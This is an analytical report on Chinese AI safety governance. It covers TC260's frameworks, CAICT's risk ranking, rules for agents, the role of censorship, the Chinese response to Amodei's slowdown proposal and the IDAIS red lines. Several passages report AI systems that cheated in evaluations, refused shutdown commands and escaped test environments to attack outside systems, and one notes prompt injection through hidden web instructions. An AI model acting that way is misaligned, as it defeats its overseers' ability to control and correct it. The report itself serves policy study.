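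The passage on weapons uses "loss of control" in another sense, to mean losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which terrorists might obtain through an AI system. The drafters were particularly worried about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. One countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. That could keep a model from learning dangerous facts, but it would not stop the model from looking them up afterwards.

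Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. A defect in a popular base model can spread to everything that other developers build on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own. Version 2.0 proposes only that developers and evaluators do more to assess how security flaws spread from such models. Sheehan and Singer reasonably find this unsatisfying. It does not address the criminals, who will not submit their models for assessment.

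Version 2.0 was no more binding than its predecessor. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. A week after the release, TC260 published practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. AI Safety in China notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks, and that an AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law around the same time created no new duties for developers.

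All this matters less if TC260 wrote the framework mainly for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience was domestic, even though TC260 published an official English translation and the drafters called for international cooperation. They note that the CAC released the framework during China's cybersecurity week and took a different initiative to the United Nations a week later, and that version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. Their argument is persuasive, but it applies to the framework as a whole. A standards committee could use the document to plan its work on labelling and incident response and still include the passage on self-copying AI largely because foreign readers expected one.

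### Framework 3.0 (2026)

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology as having helped to draft it under the CAC's guidance. OhmyNews reports that 26 institutes, universities and companies took part. TC260 kept what it calls the core logic of the earlier versions, which is to classify the risks, respond with technology and govern comprehensively.

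The largest change to the classification is that agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and embodied AI, which includes robots, now have their own entries among the application risks. Wen explains that earlier systems took data from the physical world into the digital one, whereas an agent's calculations in cyberspace now affect physical society. Zhang Ya-Qin had given much the same reason for expecting the danger to rise. TC260 has also introduced five grades of risk, and more detailed rules for each industry are to follow.

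The wording on loss of control has moved from the future to the present. In 2024 the drafters could not rule it out, and in 2025 they imagined a leap. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), they now warn that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control. They also analyse real cases, including models that cheated in evaluations and refused commands to shut down. These cases make loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction, though a refusal in a laboratory test is still far from an AI that nobody can stop.

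An appendix on agents contains the most concrete countermeasures. Operators should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions that its task requires. A person should approve high-risk operations. When an agent retires, the operator should withdraw its credentials and end any processes it has left running. OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, from hiring to departure.

The scheme works only for registered agents. It would not cover an agent that a criminal runs at home on a downloaded model, or one that has copied itself to a stranger's server, which is the case TC260 has described since 2024. But the instructions are practical for a bank or hospital that wants to use agents without giving them unrestricted access to its systems. Most of the instructions adapt methods that computer security specialists have applied to human staff for decades.

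Channing Lee, an American analyst, writes that the CAC's latest framework covers the risks of AI in biology as well as loss of control. Officials acknowledge that the treatment of open-source software is still unfinished. China National Radio (央广网, 2026), in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* ("What version 3.0 of the framework focuses on"), quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre. He said China urgently needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails. He also wants better coordination where AI overlaps with data security and the protection of personal information.

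Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which a company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and the regulator carries out spot checks. The American company Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI developers, but China has suggested nothing similar. The third party in Li's system therefore sees mainly what a company submits, unless the regulator decides to look further.

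Another new feature is a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under supervision. TC260 sets out entry requirements for each field and conditions for exempting participants from liability. The exemption should encourage companies to reveal problems they might otherwise hide, but presumably it will also attract some that mainly want to avoid liability.

Version 3.0 is still guidance. According to OhmyNews, the framework leads to national standards and then to industry rules, which companies finally apply in their own risk grading. At each step officials can add legal force or take no further action. The foreign ministry used the document immediately. When journalists asked on 15 September about American warnings of catastrophe, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited version 3.0 as evidence that China takes safety seriously, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance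 Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The day before, he had dismissed some of those warnings as fearmongering.

Guo also said that China takes "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. Xi had used the same two terms, *neisheng* (内生) and *yansheng* (衍生), in his speech in Shanghai that July. They correspond to two of the classes in the framework, where *yansheng* is usually translated as "derivative". DigiChina reads Xi's mention of inherent risks as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the design of models. Alternatively, his speechwriters may simply have borrowed the standards committee's vocabulary. In either case, China's top leader has used a classification that began in a technical document.

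### Why CAICT gives loss of control a lower priority

A list of nearly thirty risks leaves open which should come first. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, addressed this question in a late 2025 report. CAICT accepts that AGI could escape human control but makes this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considers such an escape unlikely in the near term.

The report's purpose helps to explain the ranking. In the foreword to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance"), CAICT starts from the State Council's August 2025 plan to spread AI through the whole economy. It wants to place a "safety core" inside a "flywheel" of development, in which applications and innovation drive each other. It argues that companies need a practical plan for AI safety. In its view, they cannot simply reuse their methods for cybersecurity and data security, because the sources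 of risk are more varied, the defences are still experimental and testing is harder.

For a company deciding what to do next year, ranking risks by near-term likelihood makes sense. An engineer can fix a coding assistant that helps with cyberattacks, but has no equally clear task for preventing a superintelligence from seizing power. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT tested coding models at about the same time and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

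The reasoning is weaker for a government. The urgency of a risk also depends on how bad the outcome would be and how long the preparations will take. A city may build flood defences against a storm that it expects once in a century, and it has to build them before the storm arrives. The same applies to superintelligence if, as Zeng Yi thinks, making it safe could take decades.

CAICT's expanded benchmark of February 2026 shows that it has not ignored the risk, and officials have since become more insistent about one form of the problem. In July 2026, agents from the American company OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments, bypass safety limits and attack real systems outside. The incident suggests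 that a system can escape its operators' control well before it is an AGI, so a low estimate for AGI is not a good reason to postpone work on containment. It does not refute CAICT's ranking, which concerned AGI, and people did eventually stop the agents.

The leadership has not published its own ranking. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda even before the American model Mythos raised alarm about cyberattacks in spring 2026, but that officials had not made up their minds about safety.

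### Agile governance, step by step

Xue Lan proposes agile governance to deal with this kind of uncertainty. Regulators may act too late if they wait until they fully understand a technology, but they will probably get the rules wrong if they write permanent ones at once. Xue therefore favours quick rules that officials develop with companies and can revise, with light penalties where these suffice. The science ministry's expert committee, which he chaired, made agile governance one of its principles for AI in 2019.

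China's rules on generative AI follow this pattern closely, whether or not the officials who wrote them had Xue in mind:

1. Act early. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the CAC published draft rules in April 2023.
2. Learn from the people affected. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate and made providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. No developer of a large language model could honestly promise either. After public comments, the final text of July 2023 asked for effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that a company or university does not offer to the public.
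3. Correct before punishing. The draft provided for fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final rules dropped these and, where no other law applies, rely on warnings and orders to put things right. Officials can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.
4. Leave the details to standards. TC260 could then specify how to check training data and test a model's answers, and could change these instructions without reopening the rules.
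5. Revise. The seven agencies that issued the rules called them "interim measures" from the start.

The same approach explains why TC260 has published a new framework every September. Li Yangchun describes a mechanism of "running alongside" (*suixing banpao*, 随行伴跑), in which governance keeps pace with the technology and the sandbox leaves room to make mistakes and correct them. Much of version 3.0 is about agents, which had only begun to spread when TC260 wrote version 1.0. A detailed statute from 2023 would probably have concentrated on chatbots and would now need amending.

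However, the system as a whole is not lenient. Failing the CAC's pre-launch review is a heavy penalty for a company that depends on new releases. The rules give companies flexibility in how they meet most requirements, but much less on politically sensitive content.

Agile governance also depends on mistakes being correctable. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, a regulator can order corrections and write a better rule, but a better rule comes too late once a model has helped someone release a pathogen or has escaped to servers that nobody can find. Xue's method allows officials to act firmly on such cases in advance, because it applies light penalties only where they suffice. But officials would have to recognise these cases before the harm occurs, and a process in which they learn mainly from experience gives them little help with that.

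Industry's part in the drafting has a similar drawback. Alibaba and Huawei know what a developer can realistically do, and the April 2023 draft was apparently written without that knowledge. But the two companies also have an interest in rules that they can already meet.

### OpenClaw and the rules for agents

This system was tested in the spring of 2026, when Chinese officials issued public warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. People install it on their own computers and connect it to a language model, and it can then read their files, send messages and use their accounts. According to The Korea Times, it briefly became a craze in China, even among people with no technical background. Anyone who tricks such an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, may gain the same access as its owner.

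Warnings were the quickest tool available because they needed no new law. TC260 then published a more detailed, 90-page study of autonomous agents, as reported in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The study covers four abilities of an agent (perception, planning, memory and action) and identifies 11 threats, with a response to each. Most are near-term operational problems such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. TC260 also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control, according to the newsletter.

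In May the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at discovering and blocking improper behaviour and at recovering from it, and users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say. By September, version 3.0 had added its appendix, and Chinese authorities had begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse said would be the world's first. Within about half a year, officials had gone from warning about one popular program to drafting binding requirements for agents in general.

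The May guidelines also show how broad the official idea of loss of control can be. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, together with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. On a natural reading, this includes an OpenClaw agent that deletes its owner's emails, even though the owner can still shut it down. The phrase "loss of control" in a Chinese regulation therefore does not necessarily mean that its drafters were thinking about extinction.

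The same government is pushing for rapid adoption of agents. The State Council's "AI+" plan calls for the use of agents and other new intelligent devices and software to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets give officials good reason to make agents reliable, but also reason to avoid any safety requirement that would seriously delay adoption.

### Censorship within the safety system

The main criticism of this approach is that the state counts its own hold on power as part of safety. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, while Chinese officials debate control versus speed. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, and Lee asks whose control that would be. She is not neutral, since she writes for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China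 in technology, but her evidence still deserves an answer.

Her main exhibit is an essay of September 2026 by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. HK01, in *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」* ("State security minister lists six AI risks"), summarises his list:

- threats to political security, through deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up hostility;
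- more powerful cyberattacks, for which he names two American models;
- leaks of secrets, partly because Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products;
- technological monopoly by countries that restrict exports and close off their models;
- strain on laws and institutions that have not kept up with AI;
- a transformation of warfare.

None of the six is an AI that escapes its operators. Chen's remedies begin with the party's overall leadership, followed by better monitoring and early warning. His ministry is responsible for political security and counter-espionage, so one would expect him to start there. The essay shows what the security services care about, but it does not establish how the government as a whole ranks the risks.

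Version 3.0 has similar priorities. OhmyNews reports that it covers the disasters that worry Americans but also lists "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and information that threatens the state's ideological security. TC260 counts supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, and its principles for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides. These entries support the article's conclusion that China sees AI risk as technology escaping the order of the state and society, while the United States sees it as technology escaping human control.

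The censorship affects safety work in practice. Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Lee adds that a developer usually worries more about breaking content rules than about a future dangerous capability, because a violation can damage its business now. A safety team in that position will spend its time on what the regulator checks. A company can also truthfully say that its model has passed a safety review even if the reviewers mostly checked for political content.

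Defenders of the system can reply that it can also be used to test for catastrophic misuse. China already has evaluators, banks of test questions, companies that are used to submitting their models and a regulator able to keep a product off the market. CAICT's benchmark shows how this might work. It began in 2024 with tests of content, resistance to attack and safety in applications, and two years later CAICT added tests for dangerous misuse and deception. An evaluator who checks whether a model refuses to discuss a forbidden political subject can use much the same procedure to check whether it refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious.

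This reply is strongest for misuse, where the danger usually lies in an answer that someone can read and score. Loss of control is harder to test within the system. Testers have to watch an agent carry out long tasks in a realistic environment to find out whether it would avoid shutdown or conceal its aims, and a capable model may detect that it is being watched. Experience in building lists of forbidden answers is of limited use there. The reply also does not answer the complaint about free speech, since a test bank that stops dissidents as well as terrorists is still an instrument of censorship.

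A company that fails the CAC's review cannot launch its product, whereas one that does badly on CAICT's frontier tests mostly loses a selling point. The mandatory standard for agents could narrow this difference if its drafters make passing such tests a condition of release.

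## The view that development comes first and calls to slow down serve rivals

A person can accept all of TC260's framework and still oppose slowing AI down. People who put development first think a slowdown would hurt China more than its rivals, and they distrust the Americans who propose one. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, made a proposal that seemed to confirm their suspicions.

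### The case for development first

China trails the United States in making chips. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have still narrowed the gap in models, often at a fraction of the cost, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. If every country stopped developing AI now, the United States would keep its better chips and its lead, and China would lose the years it hoped to use to catch up. Testifying to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

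A second reason comes from the party maxim that failure to develop is "the greatest source of insecurity". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned on 13 September that "certain nations and organizations" could already find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacking. If China froze its AI, it might have to defend its power grid and banks with weaker tools than the attackers had. Lee notes that Chen's remedies include building up domestic technology. She also finds little sign in the Chinese army's public doctrine of any group that favours restraint.

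Supporters of this view also consider access to AI a matter of fairness. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, called AI a "precious asset shared by all humanity", and Xi Jinping has presented China to poorer countries as a pioneer of open-source AI. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the state-backed tabloid Global Times, puts downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. A school or clinic that cannot pay American prices may be able to run one of these models. This is a good argument against restricting access to existing models, but a weaker one against slowing frontier development, because the clinic could keep its current model while the leading companies took longer to build the next one.

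Finally, the Americans who ask for restraint have long supported export controls. Washington began using these controls to slow Chinese AI in October 2022, according to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In early 2025, after DeepSeek came close to American performance in some respects, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made the controls even more important. Anthropic has since credited them with protecting the democracies' lead in computing power. Given this history, a call for a slowdown can look to someone in Beijing like the same effort to hold back Chinese AI, with a new justification.

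### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their most capable models more slowly, though not to stop training them. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to help build its own successors and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

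He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
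3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect American models from theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Global Times quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". But he wrote that pacing AI worldwide would also require China's cooperation.

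Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown. The next day, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

### How the state newspapers answered

The earliest major reply was the Global Times editorial *Targeting China's AI*, published on 13 September. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of wanting to choke off China first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. It also described "technological runaway" as a challenge for all humanity and argued that excluding China would make loss of control more likely.

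China Daily followed on 14 September, calling the three executives' position a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper's claim that they aimed to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* also quotes its remark that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." China Daily nevertheless wanted the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and saw a use for the AI safety dialogue they were planning.

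Over the following days Global Times extended the accusation to opponents of a slowdown. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported on 16 September that Chinese experts saw the same wish to contain China on both sides of the American debate. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, had rejected any moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. But if both supporting and opposing a slowdown count as signs of wanting to contain China, the accusation doesn't help decide whether a slowdown would be wise.

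Two days later, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the same companies were adding computing power, preparing new models and getting ready to sell shares. It concluded that the companies' real aim was to keep dominating the market, but granted that there were "legitimate safety concerns" about AI.

### What the officials said

Officials were more restrained. Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Lee thinks he was dismissing the idea of a slowdown. KPBS thinks he was objecting to Amodei's warnings about China, which is at least as likely, since the essay had called a Chinese lead a "grave danger".

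On 15 September Guo said of AI that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". ETV Bharat reports that he also wanted the United Nations to have the main role in governing AI and said no country or company could find effective solutions alone. That is a criticism of letting three American companies set the pace, but someone can make it and still take their fears seriously. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework, published on 14 September, also mentions the "recursive self-improvement" that worries Amodei.

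The newspapers accused Amodei of protecting his company's profits, but Guo did not do so in these two answers, or say whether China would slow down on other terms. The commerce ministry came closer to the newspapers' view when it rejected American complaints about distillation and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Before his summit with Xi on 24 September, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The summit produced no agreement to slow down, but Trump is a poor source for Beijing's reasons.

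Chinese officials have been willing to hold up an important new industry before, when they controlled the terms. In 2023, Chinese companies postponed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, according to a September 2026 Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. The delay affected product releases, and companies could presumably keep training models.

### What Chinese academics doubted

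Global Times also interviewed three Chinese specialists. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, said Anthropic faced growing competition from Chinese open-source models. In her view, Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his company's advantage. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

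Liu Shaoshan, who directs work on embodied AI at a Shenzhen research institute and once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem "more powerful, mysterious, and even dangerous than it actually is". He argued that if people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, they will treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which gives it political importance and a higher valuation and makes it harder for new competitors to enter the industry.

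None of the three said that AI could not cause human extinction. Liu came closest to doubting the danger, but he also said people should take long-term risks seriously. Their words come from a newspaper that was campaigning against the essay and may have left out anything they conceded to Amodei.

Earlier Chinese doubts, such as Xu Zongben's in 2020, were mostly about timing. Someone who expects AGI to take decades has a reason to oppose slowing down now, even if they think extinction is possible later.

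It is harder to tell whether the founders of Chinese AI companies hold this view. Lee says the companies do real safety work but say little about it in public. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. The founders have an obvious commercial interest in continuing development, but we can't infer from that how dangerous they think AI is.

### Whether a suspect motive matters

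Western critics have questioned Amodei's interests too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. He agrees with Amodei that unrestrained competition between AI companies is dangerous, but does not think Amodei should set the pace, even if his concern is genuine.

The Chinese newspapers tend not to separate a speaker's motive from whether the claim is true. A bad motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Motive matters most when the only evidence is the speaker's word.

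METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so the evidence for it does not depend on Amodei's word, and a senior CAC official had warned of the same kind of escape before Amodei published his essay. TC260's drafters, who presumably have no interest in Anthropic's commercial success, also see a tendency towards self-improvement. However, outsiders cannot easily check how much AI has sped up research inside American companies since the summer, and the forecast of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own judgement. Liu's point about incentives is a good reason to treat both claims cautiously. The evaluators Amodei wants inside each company could check some of this. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with them.

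The companies may be sincere in calling for a slowdown even as they speed up, because each may fear that stopping alone would mean losing the market to its competitors. That fear is a reason for them to slow down together, as Amodei proposed, but a company that never intended to stop could also use it as an excuse.

Amodei's interests cannot explain the earlier warnings of Chinese scientists such as Gao Wen and Zeng Yi, who had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Chinese companies also have an interest, because they stand to sell more of their cheap models if nobody slows down. Ignoring everyone with an interest would therefore exclude much of the opposition to Amodei as well.

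### Whether export controls weaken an offer to cooperate

Whether the country that is behind loses most from a freeze depends on the terms of the freeze. If the leading companies stopped at a certain level of capability and everyone else could continue until they reached it, China would gain because it is catching up. Trump seems to have had something like this in mind when he called the campaign to restrain AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. But China would lose if it had to stop at its present level, or if a shortage of chips kept it from ever reaching the limit. Export controls are meant to create such a shortage, so Chinese critics have good reason to judge them together with the slowdown.

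The controls therefore weaken Amodei's offer, though they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by KPBS, asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that some analysts already consider the controls a form of pacing that Washington has forced on China. On that view, Amodei is asking China to accept a second limit while the first stays in place.

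The Chinese complaint that American chip curbs hold the country back has weaknesses. China Daily says the curbs have failed, citing the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3. If so, they can hardly be keeping China behind. NDTV adds that Chinese companies can rent the best American chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, and that Beijing has avoided buying Nvidia's H200, which Trump was willing to sell, to develop its own industry. So part of the shortage is China's choice, although a government that expects to be cut off again has some reason to make it.

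The usual Western reply is that an American company a year ahead of its Chinese competitors can spend six months on safety and still be ahead, while one that is level with them would fall behind. Amodei also thinks that an authoritarian government with the best AI would be a danger to the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop alone but finds the claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and how that lead would turn into military domination. He also notes that an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength might not stay under American control either.

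Another reply is that Washington could use the export controls as a bargaining chip. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal. A threat works only if the other side can end it by agreeing. In November Amodei was still calling for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which gives Beijing no reason to expect relief if it slows down. The United States and the Soviet Union did sign arms treaties while Washington and its allies kept an embargo on advanced technology, but by then the two countries' nuclear forces were roughly equal and neither was asking the other to accept second place.

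Chinese scientists who favour cooperation had developed a different approach before the essay appeared. The red lines that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have endorsed with foreign colleagues would apply equally to the country ahead and the country behind, and China could accept them without agreeing to stay behind. They would still require inspection, which both governments are wary of. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

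China also has reasons to cooperate that do not depend on trusting Amodei. In August, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, so Chinese developers may soon face the problem OpenAI had in July.

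## Scientists as coordinators between governments, companies and countries

For most of the past three years, Chinese and American scientists have met to discuss the dangers of AI more regularly than their governments have. The governments agreed to a continuing dialogue only in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. By then, scientists from the two countries and elsewhere had written five joint statements, presented some of them to Chinese officials and spoken at a US senator's panel in Washington, but they had no power to make anyone act on what they said.

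### Why academics

Supporters of this role say academic scientists understand the systems, have no product to sell, hold no government office and can stay in touch when officials will not talk.

Some of the clearest statements of the argument come from Britain. Madeline Carr, a professor at University College London, wrote in China Daily that scientists can keep communicating where others struggle because they "tend to be apolitical" (Carr, in *Country provides platform for AI development*, 2025). *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that scientists are also more comfortable than politicians with admitting uncertainty, but warns that policymakers can co-opt independent experts, reframe what they say or blame them.

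The most direct Chinese statement on scientists as coordinators comes from 16 scientific and technological associations, including the China Computer Federation, which published a joint initiative on AI governance in April 2026. *New initiative advocates for global AI governance* (Jiang, 2026) reports that they said such associations play an important part in building consensus on governance and putting it into practice. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* reports that they based this on their "professional, neutral, and cross-border role". They were speaking for associations, not individual professors. Yao and Xue have often called for countries to cooperate, which is a different claim from saying that scientists should arrange that cooperation.

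The associations' neutrality is also open to question. They opposed "technological hegemony" and supported an AI governance body under the United Nations, as the Chinese government does.

Yao and Xue are career academics, but some of the other scientists in this report have closer ties to companies or government. Tang Jie, who signed one of the joint statements, is both a Tsinghua professor and chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu. Fu Ying was a vice minister, and Zhou Bowen now chairs a group that writes national standards. These ties make it harder for foreigners to treat them as independent.

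There is better evidence that scientists stay in touch. Yaqi Li points out in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* that the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has held twelve rounds since October 2019, despite a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Private foundations fund the dialogue. Li contrasts it with climate cooperation, which depended on the two countries' leaders and shrank when Donald Trump withdrew his support.

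### Five tasks

Coordination involves at least five kinds of work:

- Convening brings together people who would not otherwise meet. In October 2023, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin did this with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The four convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists.
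- Translating evidence means explaining research to officials in terms they can use. Zheng Nanning's Politburo briefing of April 2025 is an example, though outsiders do not know whether it included the warning about self-improving AI that Concordia AI reported from him three months later.
- Drafting produces wording that others can adopt. The 16 associations put loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" in the same document as privacy leaks and false information.
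- Testing finds out what a model will do. Xinhua Silk Road's *AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students from three universities attacking language models with automated methods at Shanghai AI Laboratory. One prompt asked about the geography of the "Azkaban Desert", a place that does not exist, presumably to see whether the model would invent an answer.
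- Carrying messages abroad lets one country hear what people in another are thinking. Xue did this in April 2026, when he told US Senator Bernie Sanders how China regulates AI and where the two countries might work together.

Independence matters most for testing, because a tester with a stake in the result may overlook a dangerous model. A messenger can be useful without being independent. If Xue is close to the Chinese government, Americans have reason to doubt that he speaks only for himself, but they also have a better chance of learning from him what Beijing might accept.

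### From one sentence to a programme

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures showed that concern about extinction was not confined to the West, though the statement was easy to sign because it contained no specific demands.

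The first IDAIS meeting, held that October at Ditchley Park near Oxford, went much further. Russell's research centre published the text in English and Chinese as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The 19 signatories included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They made three main requests:

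1. Governments should require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. They should also monitor large data centres, record AI incidents and have independent auditors examine frontier developers.
2. Governments should define red lines, meaning things an AI system must never do. If a system crosses one, its operators should immediately shut down the system and every copy. Developers of the most advanced systems should show regulators, during training and again before release, that this will not happen.
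3. Leading developers should spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Governments should fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

The Chinese version is slightly stronger than the English. In English, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while in Chinese they believe it "will" (*jiang*, 将). In English, developers "should" demonstrate safety to regulators' satisfaction, while in Chinese they "must" (*bixu*, 必须) do so to obtain approval, which sounds more like a licensing requirement. These differences may only reflect a translator's choices, but they do not support the suspicion that Chinese scientists warn foreigners about extinction and tell their compatriots something milder.

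### Red lines in Beijing

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Xue, Fu Ying and Huang Tiejun joined the signatories, as did Geoffrey Hinton. The first meeting had called for red lines without saying what they were. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists proposed five:

- An AI system must be unable to copy or improve itself unless people expressly approve and take part.
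- No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

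The rule on deception helps enforce the other four, because a deceptive model of the kind Yao worried about could undermine any test of whether it could break them. The scientists therefore placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to use thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof.

The wording raises two problems. First, three of the lines prohibit an ability, while the one on power-seeking prohibits an action. A system that could carry out a destructive cyberattack would break the rule even if it never did so. This is strict, but it lets regulators act before anyone is hurt. Second, somebody has to decide what "unduly" and "substantially" mean. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no international body existed to rule on whether they had crossed the line on cyberattacks.

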